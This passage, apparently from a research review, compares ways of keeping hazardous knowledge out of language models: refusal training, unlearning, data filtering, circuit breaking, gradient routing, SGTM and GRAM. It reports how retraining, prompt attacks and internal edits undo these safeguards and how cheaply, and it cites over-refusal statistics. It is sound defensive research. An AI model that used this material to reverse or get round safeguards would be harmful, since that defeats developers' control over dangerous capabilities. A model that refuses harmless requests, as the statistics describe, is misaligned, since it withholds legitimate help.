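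Averaged over the eight models, this score was 0.47 with no added defence and 0.80 with INSEP. The next best defence reached 0.56. INSEP helped some models much more than others. Mistral 7B's score rose from 0.25 to 0.63, while Phi-4's rose only from 0.62 to 0.73.

These results do not show whether INSEP is better than Coalson and Hong's method, because that method was not among the six rivals and the two teams used different attacks. More importantly, Brugere and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on harmful data, which they treat as a separate threat, or an attacker who optimises specifically against the defended model. Coalson and Hong mainly tested attacks that used prompts. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that models trained against a simulated attacker often fail when a real attack differs even slightly from the simulation. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence that developers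 can make refusal harder to bypass with prompts or remove by editing the model, but they are little evidence of what would happen in the earlier example, where a customer retrains the assistant on Lisp.

### Why a developer might still prefer refusal

A model trained to refuse can take context into account. It can explain to a nurse how a toxin affects the body but decline to help someone produce it, although both answers draw on the same chemistry. Removal targets whole subjects, so it can't make this distinction. It may also make a model worse at recognising dangerous requests about the subjects removed. Siddiqui and colleagues cite work arguing that leaving out data on undesired capabilities gives a model poorer internal representations of them, which makes its behaviour harder to control.

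Refusal also takes little training to revise. Each round of Coalson and Hong's method uses about 10,000 examples, far fewer than pretraining uses, and training add-on parameters equal to about 5% of the model's size worked nearly as well as training the whole model. A developer can correct a model that refuses too much or too little in the next update, whereas correcting the same mistake after data filtering may require another pretraining run.

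When Jin and colleagues deleted the parts of their models that held hazardous biology knowledge, ten related subjects in biology and health accounted for 57% to 75% of the lost MMLU accuracy, though they make up only 15% of the questions. Refusal training with INSEP left the overall MMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B almost unchanged. In the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, however, refusal training with DPO reduced the MMLU score from 58.1% to 49.7%, while the unlearning method RMU reduced it only to 57.1%.

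The drawback is that models also refuse more harmless requests. Across Coalson and Hong's five models, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered fell from an average of 92% to 80%. Some rival defences did far worse, and one took Llama 3 8B from 98% to 18%. Ordinary requests were barely affected, so most users lose little. But a virologist's everyday questions are much more like the suspicious ones, so over-refusal most affects the specialists for whom the developer kept the knowledge in the model. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of the performance loss usually blamed on alignment comes from restricting capabilities rather than from teaching models to follow people's intentions. They cite over-refusal as evidence, but concede that the two effects are hard to separate because developers train for both at once.

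The argument from context is also limited because, as Wybitul pointed out, the model can't verify users' claims about who they are. Refusal therefore works best when the wording of a request reveals its purpose.

### The missing comparison

The two main papers on capability isolation do not test it against refusal training, even though that is what most developers use. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering, two ways of fine-tuning separate versions for each subject, and one unlearning method. Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods. Both papers dismiss refusal training in their introductions, based on earlier work. Two other recent studies make similar choices. *DETER* (2026) compares suppressing a subject during pretraining with filtering and unlearning, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses RMU as its example of a safeguard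 added afterwards.

One practical reason is that loss and four-choice tests barely detect refusal. Another is that GRAM's models had never been through post-training. Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules, so it is unclear how an isolated model would behave as a finished product.

Łucki and colleagues directly compared refusal training with unlearning. They applied the same recovery attempts to three versions of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model: one trained with DPO to refuse questions on the hazardous subjects, one treated with RMU and one with NPO. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology before and after a very small amount of further training on harmless material. The last column is the share of lost accuracy recovered, calculated from the other figures and the original model's score of 64.4%.

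| Method | Before | After | Lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |
| RMU (unlearning) | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |

The refusal-trained model ranked between the two unlearned models, and more of the same training fully restored all three. Because the training material was unrelated to the test questions, the paper concludes that these unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, as safety training does. This is evidence against unlearning but not against isolation, because no version of the model had the knowledge filtered out or deleted. The study also covers only one fairly small model from 2023 and one method of refusal training, which is much simpler than the defences of 2026.

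Other comparisons test models with prompts. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that DPO usually cut the success rate of harmful and adversarial prompts to between 5% and 10%. Its own method cut the rate to nearly zero, but it also makes the model forget harmless skills outside one chosen domain. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) tested refusal taught by demonstration, RMU, circuit breaking (which disrupts the internal states behind harmful output) and another unlearning method on the same harmful questions, using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It also checked all of them for over-refusal on 250 harmless questions. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) classifies a version of DPO that rewards refusal as an unlearning method, so the categories overlap and some results published as unlearning are partly results about refusal.

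The evidence that isolation withstands retraining better than refusal does is indirect. One study found refusal about as fragile as unlearning, and several others found unlearning more fragile than filtering or isolation. The size of the second gap varies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* retrained models of 1.8 billion parameters on the restricted subject. Making up for the removal of individual tokens from the training data took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while making up for the removal of whole documents took only 1.5 times as many. DPO held up slightly better than RMU in the test by Łucki and colleagues, so a small refusing model might not fall far behind one trained on filtered documents. However, the token-filtering study found that the gap between RMU and filtering widens as models grow.

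Jin and colleagues already have most of what a direct test would need, because their full and public models differ only in the removable parts. They could train the full model to refuse, retrain it and the public model on the same data, and score written answers instead of multiple-choice letters so that refusals count.

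## Experiments that leave the knowledge out of training

A model trained on filtered data should have no hidden knowledge for retraining to uncover. How close developers get to this depends on how well they identify the text to leave out.

### From a definition to a filtered corpus

The developer first has to define the subject to remove, usually by collecting examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used 24,453 papers related to hazardous biology as examples of what to remove and 66,360 papers on general biology as examples of what to keep, all from the makers of WMDP. Web text is more varied than scientific papers, so they also had a language model rewrite some papers as lectures, exams and articles.

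The developer uses example documents to train a classifier, a smaller model that scores how likely a document is to concern the subject. The developer then chooses a threshold, removes every document that scores above it, and pretrains as usual. Researchers normally add other documents to the filtered corpus or repeat part of it. Otherwise, the filtered model might do worse simply because it was trained on less text.

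Developers can also filter single tokens. A document filter has to keep or discard a whole article, even if it is about greenhouse farming and has only one sentence on food poisoning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried two ways to filter tokens instead. With loss masking, the restricted tokens stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them.

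### What the classifier gets wrong

A false negative is a restricted document that the filter misses, and the model learns from it. A false positive is a harmless document that the filter removes. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are on the restricted subject, and the developer tries two thresholds:

| Threshold | Restricted documents removed | Restricted documents left | Harmless documents removed |
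|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Low | 9,800 | 200 | 70,000 |

Recall is the share of restricted documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of removed documents that are restricted. At the high threshold, both are 80%. At the low threshold, recall rises to 98% and precision falls to 9,800 / 79,800, or 12%. The low threshold leaves a tenth as much restricted text in the training data, but it also removes 7% of the harmless documents. These losses are unlikely to be spread evenly. A classifier for hazardous virology will wrongly flag a vaccine paper far more often than it will a recipe, so knowledge close to the restricted topic is reduced the most.

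Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random to see how much labeling errors matter. A few wrong labels weakened the filter considerably, and each further error did less harm. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold and training larger models, though aggressive filtering also reduced performance in general.

A classifier that scores well on a test can still be a poor filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used Claude models to write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on this test, with an F1 score of 0.96, against 0.94 for a much smaller model trained for the task. F1 combines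 precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried it as a second stage after the small model. This two-stage filter slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous knowledge. The team suspects that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

The small classifier alone worked better. It lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the other tests. Guessing would score 25%, so the drop removed 33% of the above-chance accuracy. Since the unfiltered model was not far above guessing, the experiment is weak evidence about a model with real expertise. Chen and colleagues left retraining to future work.

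Labeling is the main expense in filtering. The most compute-intensive filter in *Deep Ignorance*, including training its classifier, used 0.83% as much computation as training the language model, whereas making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Rathi and Radford got labels more cheaply from another language model, Gemma 2 9B. They identified about 600 internal features that respond to medical text, marked the words that activated them, and trained a small classifier on the result. Even labels for whole sentences or documents trained a token classifier almost as well. But this method relies on an annotating model that understands the subject far better than the model being trained. Rathi and Radford point out that such a gap becomes harder to find as models grow, and a developer training the most capable model in the world may not have such an annotator.

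### *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens contained a larger share of scientific text and instruction-following examples.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, and a classifier then checked whether the flagged documents were about the restricted subject. The list caught 98% of the restricted documents in a varied test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were restricted. The "strong" filter used the list alone and removed 8.4% of documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in the last phase. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but added the classifier in the last phase, where it removed 5.0%.

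Models can guess many of the answers on the usual WMDP test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, and three other models picked the right answer more than half the time without seeing the question. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly. They also ran a second version in which the tested model never sees the options together, and they compared the probability it gave each answer separately.

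| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

On the second version, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. On multiple choice, both filtered models stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing, and filtering removed only 42% to 50% of the above-chance accuracy. Documents that slipped past the filter may explain some of the remaining accuracy, but a model can also rule out bad options with ordinary biology or test-taking habits. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, because both scores rose by about two points when the team gave both kinds of model about 99,000 practice questions.

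The authors report no degradation of unrelated capabilities, though the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The weak filter raised the average score on the general tests by 1.8 points. Most of that rise came from a seven-point improvement in predicting the last word of a passage, which the removal of virology data is very unlikely to have caused. With one training run per filter, differences of a point or two probably mean little.

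In their main test, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on the 24,453 hazardous-biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. In earlier work, safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the alternatives they tested. They also gained no hazardous knowledge from the same amount of training on unrelated encyclopedia text. By contrast, the refusing model that Łucki and colleagues tested regained most of its lost accuracy after a little harmless training.

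To go further than filtering, the team had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the models learned enough biology vocabulary from even the false papers to guess better.

### Circuit breaking as a second layer

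The main comparison method in these experiments was circuit breaking, which trains small add-on parameters at several layers of a finished model. The training aims to leave the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text and to make it orthogonal to the original activity on restricted text, so that it has no component in the original direction. If a layer's original activity is (1, 0), for example, (0, 1) meets the goal because the dot product, 1 × 0 + 0 × 1, is zero. Later layers that relied on the original pattern no longer receive it.

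Before retraining, neither method was clearly better. Circuit breaking led to slightly lower scores on multiple choice, while filtering led to lower scores when the answers were scored separately. Circuit breaking also held up better when the prompt included 16 worked examples, but filtering did better on average against automatically optimised prompts. Filtering withstood retraining better than circuit breaking, which quickly stopped working even when the new training text had nothing to do with biology.

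O'Brien and colleagues then applied circuit breaking to filtered models. The combination resisted worked examples and direct interference with the model's internal activity better than filtering alone, and did about as well on the other tests. Filtering cannot prevent a model from using restricted documents supplied in the prompt, but adding circuit breaking impaired this ability. However, no combination withstood retraining and supplied documents together.

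The two methods complement each other because filtering limits what the model knows and circuit breaking limits what it can do with restricted text when answering. Circuit breaking is less durable, however. Someone who has the weights can probably remove it by training the model further on almost any data, leaving an ordinary filtered model. Circuit breaking is therefore more useful on a model that users reach only through prompts.

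### Removing words instead of documents

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but some contained short French quotations, and the model learned some basic French from them. A filter that removes whole documents could have prevented this only by discarding a lot of English text.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related knowledge to keep. They trained 521-million-parameter models on corpora after filtering out between 3% and 50% of the tokens. At any given loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering predicted biology text better than models trained with document filtering.

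They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model needs to match a filtered one on medical text. The gap widened with size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with document filtering did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. For token removal, the fraction was about a 7,000th. The second figure is hard to take literally, because the trained models span only about two orders of magnitude in computation and a factor of 7,000 probably relies on extending the unfiltered models' curve well below the smallest of them.

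Loss also makes token filtering look better than it is, because the method acts directly on the predictions that loss measures. The authors therefore also tested the largest models with questions. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop in performance outside biology and medicine. Token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as unfiltered models. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering had a milder effect.

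Token removal also withstood retraining better than document filtering, as the earlier comparison with RMU showed, and loss masking fell between the two. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison at about 1 billion parameters and found a smaller advantage. Undoing token removal took 2.2 times as much retraining as undoing document filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford's figures imply a factor of about 9. The models differed in size and training, so neither figure is a reliable guide for developers.

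### How much retraining is enough

Filtering also looks far more fragile in *DETER* than in *Deep Ignorance*. With document filtering alone, a model needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers, about 1/3,000 of the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*.

Much of the difference probably comes from the target used to define recovery. The models in *DETER* were trained on educational web pages, so a little further training on medical papers teaches them the style of those papers as well as the content, and both lower the loss. The unfiltered model that set the target had no such further training. A fairer test would retrain both models and then compare them. *Deep Ignorance* tested its models with factual questions, which learning a new style does little to help answer. Its models were also nearly seven times as large and were trained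 on far more text.

Even 305 million tokens is not a large amount. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of retraining can almost certainly run thousands. They expect the obstacle to be finding good training data, and cite the cost of building WMDP as evidence that collecting such data takes money and experts.

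The argument is plausible for hazardous biology, where some of the needed text may be hard to find or dangerous to assemble, but it fails where the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues tested such a case by leaving viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed within 0.008 nats (a unit of loss) of the unfiltered models on other proteins. Retraining on the missing sequences, most of which are in public databases, restored almost all the lost performance and cost under $80 for the largest model. The Lisp assistant would be in the same position, since anyone can download Lisp code.

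The protein models also show some indirect recovery. The largest filtered model was originally worse than the unfiltered model at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Further training on measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had never excluded, closed 63% of that gap. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which reopened most of the gap. So the filtered model had mainly become better at predicting the effects of mutations in general.

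Whether scale helps the defender depends on the measure. Filtering did more damage to larger models before retraining, in both language and proteins, but the evidence after retraining is mixed. The cost of restoring the protein models rose with size, both in dollars and as a share of pretraining, but Rathi and Radford found that this share fell with size. One reason for the difference is that they gave larger models more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. In *DETER*, the number of retraining tokens needed after document filtering hardly changed between 113 million and 1 billion parameters.

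Larger models might also learn more from whatever the filter misses. Rathi and Radford suggest, as a caveat to their own results, that a sufficiently capable model could acquire a dangerous skill from a handful of leaked examples. Filtering would then work better as models grow, but only up to a point, after which it would work worse. This reversal has not appeared in models of up to 3 billion parameters, and in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which studies isolation with imperfect labels, leakage fell as models grew to 64 million parameters. However, the concern is about large models, and all of these are small by current standards.

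Glarou and Jaggi try to make relearning harder by using some of the documents that the filter removes. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, their method takes one step in the opposite direction on the most clearly medical documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. At 1 billion parameters, the model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to reach the target. That is 20 times as many as after filtering alone, but still only 0.01% of the number used in pretraining. The model lost more biology knowledge than with document filtering but less than with token removal. The method also makes classifier errors more harmful, because a harmless document wrongly labelled as medical now trains the model against useful knowledge.

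### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Filtering gives a model no signal that knowledge is missing. Asked about medicine, a filtered model may produce fluent nonsense, as with the bone cysts, even though the developer would prefer it to decline. Some researchers doubted that filtered models could be taught to decline, because models trained on less toxic text had been worse at recognising toxicity and harder to train to respond to it properly.

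Rathi and Radford trained each of their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer general ones, then gave it new questions of both kinds. Models trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more general questions. Models trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model failed to learn the distinction and refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

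Their explanation is that a model trained with token removal only has to detect words it has rarely or never seen. Recognising toxicity is harder because toxic sentences consist largely of familiar words. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish propensities, such as rudeness, which need no precise knowledge, from facts that a model learns from a small set of documents. They suspect that leaving bad examples out of training can backfire for propensities but not for facts.

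This removes one objection to combining the two safeguards. Filtering need not make a model harder to control, and refusal training can cover prompts that a model with filtering alone would answer with confident errors. If someone gets past the refusal, the model still has little knowledge of the subject. The combination is crude, however, because the filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Such a model could refuse every question on a missing subject, but it would struggle to answer a nurse's question while refusing a dangerous one in the same field. Rathi and Radford also did not retrain the refusing models on medicine, so nobody knows whether the two safeguards together are harder to undo than filtering alone.

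### One run, one set of capabilities

A filtered model lacks knowledge of the subject no matter who uses it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could release the filtered model to the public and train a copy on the removed material for trusted users. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in pretraining, and they infer that adding the material later would be reasonably efficient for the developer but still expensive for an adversary. These two claims are in tension, because the developer's main advantage is a sorted collection of everything the filter removed, and an adversary who assembled a similar collection would benefit from the same efficiency.

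O'Brien and colleagues propose leaving the model unchanged and connecting it to a database of dual-use knowledge when a trusted user asks. This avoids a second training run, but the model then has to look up information in a field it was not trained on. A developer who wants only some users to have a model with the expertise in its weights needs either two models or one with a removable component.

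## Experiments that confine a capability to removable parts

Capability isolation controls which parameters learn from the restricted text, so the developer can keep those parameters for the people it trusts and delete them for everyone else. One training run can then serve both groups.

### From gradients to gradient routing

When a model trains on a piece of text, an algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. This number is the weight's gradient. In the simplest form of training, a weight w with gradient g changes as follows:

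w ← w − η · g

The learning rate η is a small constant. Training changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Most weights have a nonzero gradient on most texts, so ordinary training spreads knowledge of a subject through the whole model, where it is hard to find.

A mask multiplies the gradient by a number m that depends on the weight and on the kind of text:

w ← w − η · m · g

A weight with m = 1 learns from the text as usual, and a weight with m = 0 learns nothing from it. For example, a hypothetical model has one shared weight of 0.50 and one virology weight of 0.20, with gradients of 0.4 and 0.3 on a virology paper and a learning rate of 0.1. Ordinary training would move the weights to 0.46 and 0.17. If the developer masks the shared weight, it stays at 0.50 and only the virology weight moves. Both weights still help to predict the text, so the virology weight learns what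 the shared weight doesn't already provide. Setting the virology weight to zero after training removes what the model learned from the paper.

The developer could also switch the virology weight off whenever the model reads general text. The shared weights would then receive the same updates as in a model trained on filtered data, so deleting the virology weight would leave that model. In practice, researchers loosen these rules because the removable part learns its subject badly if the shared weights never adapt to it, and because real corpora contain unlabelled restricted text.

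The idea comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. Their masks act on the paths that backpropagation follows through the network. For an internal unit v, the routed gradient of the loss L is

∂̃L/∂v = Σ α(v,u) · ∂̃L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over the units u that take input from v, and α sets how much of the gradient passes along each connection for a given text. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting an α to 0 blocks the gradient along that connection. The masks apply only during the backward pass, so they don't change the model's prediction.

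The team trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and treated the fifth that mention forests, trees or woodland as restricted. They added spare neurons, routed selected words from the restricted stories into them, deleted the neurons after training and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair it. With every restricted story labelled, data filtering withstood retraining best, and routing did only about as well as the unlearning method RMU once the team allowed for the general damage routing caused. When labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 restricted stories. But routing also made the model worse at the remaining stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed text.

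A test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters came closer to a real hazard. Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising loss by 1.69 on the hazardous-biology papers that accompany WMDP and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The team then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and retrained it on two of the biology papers. Afterward, loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. Some virology knowledge had therefore collected in the deleted neurons, although retraining on two documents is a very weak attack.

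### SGTM and the biology of Wikipedia

*Beyond Data Filtering*, from December 2025, describes a stricter version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It reserves a few neurons and one attention head in every layer. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. The main experiment reserved 64 of 4,096 neurons and 1 of 32 heads.

SGTM uses a gradient mask and a parameter mask. On text labelled as restricted, the gradient mask sets the shared weights' gradients to zero after all gradients have been computed normally, so only the reserved weights change. On text confidently labelled as harmless, the parameter mask sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its prediction, which trains the shared weights to work without them. Text with no confident label trains the whole model as usual. Cloud and colleagues used masks that stopped gradients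 partway through the network, which distorted the updates to other weights and still let restricted text change some of the shared ones. SGTM avoids both problems by zeroing gradients only after they have all been computed.

The team trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier marked 3.7% of the text as biology, the restricted subject. For comparison, a weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each model's compute penalty, the share of training computation that an unfiltered model could have saved and still reached the same loss.

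| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers are there because the training steps saved by filtering were used on more general text. SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. The weak filter kept even more of those subjects, but it also left in any biology in the medical articles.

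For the retraining test, the team trained each model on an even mix of biology and other text until its biology loss fell to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | Steps to full recovery | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM withstood seven times as much retraining as unlearning did, and as much as strict filtering did. Recovering the capability took roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the whole corpus contained, which was about 137 million tokens. The model therefore seems to have learned the subject again rather than uncovered knowledge it still had.

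SGTM's general performance was a little worse than that of the filtered models, and a weaker model needs more improvement to recover. The team therefore repeated the test against filtered models stopped early, when their general performance was slightly worse than SGTM's. SGTM then recovered in about as many steps as the model trained with the weak filter. Its biology loss also fell faster at the start, so some of the biology knowledge it had lost was probably easier to restore than the rest.

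The more serious problem is that SGTM also weakened the model meant for users who are supposed to keep the capability. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85% before deletion, so the complete model had learned little biology. When the team reserved more neurons and let biology text train some shared weights, the penalty fell to 30% before deletion and was 88% after. That gives a usable pair of models, but the 350-step result was obtained with the strict masks, and the looser version may be easier to retrain.

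### How GRAM divides the work

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, tries to produce several such versions at once. A standard language model alternates between attention and blocks of neurons called MLPs, which process each position in the text separately. Roland and colleagues keep a large core MLP in every layer and add a small auxiliary module for each restricted subject. The output of the enlarged layer is

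h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core MLP, and E₂ to E_N are the auxiliary modules. Each switch mᵢ is 0 or 1, and m₁ is always 1. With four restricted subjects, the setting (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives a model that has virology but none of the other three. In the 800-million-parameter model, the core had 6,400 neurons per layer and each module had 640, for a total of 49.2 million parameters per module. The label on the text determines which module is used during training, and the developer chooses afterwards. In a mixture-of-experts design, the model would learn which module to use.

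Two probabilities control the training. The auxiliary spread, p_as, is the chance that the core also learns from a batch of restricted text. The robustness setting, p_cr, is the chance that a random module is included when training on a batch of general text.

| Batch | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text, most of the time | Core | Core |
| General text, with probability p_cr | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
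| Restricted text, with probability p_as | Core and matching module | Core and matching module |
| Restricted text, otherwise | Core and matching module | Matching module |

In this table, "core" means everything the subjects share, including attention and the weights that represent words. Each group of weights also has its own optimiser, the algorithm that applies the updates. The usual optimiser relies partly on past gradients, so a single one for the whole model could keep changing a module while the model trains on text that the module was not supposed to learn from.

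In its summary for general readers, Anthropic says that the general-purpose weights are temporarily frozen on restricted text and only the matching module learns. In the 800-million-parameter run, however, p_as was 0.5, so the general-purpose weights learned from half of the restricted batches. If they had never learned from virology papers, the training rules alone would guarantee that deleting the virology module removed what those papers taught. Because they did learn from some of them, researchers have to measure how much of that knowledge remains after deletion.

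Roland and colleagues varied the setting p_as across a series of runs with a 26-million-parameter model and measured compute ratios, which equal 1 for an ordinary model trained on all the data.

| | p_as = 0 | p_as = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Restricted subjects, module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Restricted subjects, module deleted | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| The same, after retraining | 0.78 | 0.97 |

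Retraining brought back nearly everything when the core was always learning. Always freezing the core gave the strongest removal but made the model worse at every subject, including the ones trusted users would pay for. The team recommends values between 0.3 and 0.5.

The robustness setting, p_cr, also involves a trade-off. At p_cr = 0, the model scored 0.98 on general text with all modules deleted but 0.87 with one switched on, because the modules had not been trained on general text and interfered with the model's processing of it. At p_cr = 1, the score with all modules deleted fell to 0.79, because the core had been trained to work with a module present.

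### Adapters and MaxEnt

GRAM's closest competitor is much simpler. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer would multiply its input x by a large table of weights W, the adapted layer computes

W x + B A x

The adapter's two tables, A and B, are long and thin, so they have far fewer entries than W. In the 800-million-parameter model, W has 1,600 × 6,400 entries, or about 10.2 million. A and B each have a short side of 128, so together they have 128 × (1,600 + 6,400) entries, or about 1.0 million.

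Roland and colleagues first trained a model on general text only and froze it. They then trained a separate adapter for each restricted subject, mixing in some general text to preserve the model's other abilities. Without an adapter, the model is a filtered model, trained on no restricted text as long as the labels are right. This is a stronger guarantee than GRAM provides. Because the adapters share a base, the developer can also produce all the versions with about as much compute as one training run.

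MaxEnt is the unlearning method in these experiments. It trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about restricted text (the forget set), while ordinary training continues on the retain set. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits, while one token at 97% and three at 1% each give about 0.24 bits. Roland and colleagues ran MaxEnt for 2,000 steps for each combination of subjects and tuned its settings separately each time, so its poor results are not due to careless use.

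### Children's stories

The smallest experiment used 2 million machine-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave each of four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, its own module in a 26-million-parameter model. They retrained every model on 128 short sequences per removed topic, about 33,000 tokens, and averaged the compute ratios over three training runs.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
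|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM matched filtering in every column, and MaxEnt regained almost everything. The adapters appear to remove more than filtering does, but the model beneath them was also worse at general stories, and a weaker model predicts every topic less well. DEMix, an earlier design with a separate expert for each topic and no large shared core, shows this effect most strongly. Each expert had to learn the basics of language from its own small set of stories, so DEMix learned little and recovered the least.

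Given the start of a story in which a boy called Samuel hears a whirring noise outside before dawn, for example, GRAM with its alien module wrote about a small glowing alien in the yard. After the module was deleted, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. Both versions were equally fluent.

The separation also held when the team raised the number of modules from 4 to 20. General performance stayed at around 0.88, and performance on kept topics stayed between 0.89 and 0.91. After retraining, removed topics scored between 0.71 and 0.84, and the scores tended to be higher in models with more modules. Some weakening of the separation is unsurprising, because each topic has less text of its own when there are more modules. A developer with dozens of restricted subjects would have to check whether the weakening continues beyond 20.

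### Four dual-use subjects

In the next experiment, Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on real documents. The core data was about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. The researchers included general scientific papers in the core data and processed them in the same way as the restricted ones. Otherwise, a module might have scored well just by learning what a scientific paper looks like.

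GRAM and the adapters both came close to data filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, and they resisted retraining about as well as filtering did. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions, each with at most one restricted subject. MaxEnt scored low on removed subjects at first, but retraining mostly reversed the drop.

GRAM was trained on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear papers at three times their share of the data, and on Lisp at four times its share. The team raised these rates because its method of combining gradients had weakened the modules. GRAM's match with filtering on the kept subjects was therefore partly a result of tuning, though the team did not tune the removal of capabilities this way.

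The adapters may be the better choice here, because they did as well as GRAM, need no special routing during pretraining, and their removal is guaranteed when labels are complete. Roland and colleagues point out that the setting favours adapters, because each subject had little data and the models were trained on it only once. An adapter has limited capacity and might do worse than GRAM if trained on a large field. The shape of the removable part seems to matter little. In models of 100 million parameters, GRAM's scores barely changed when the team built it with adapters instead of extra neurons, and the same was true of separately trained parts.

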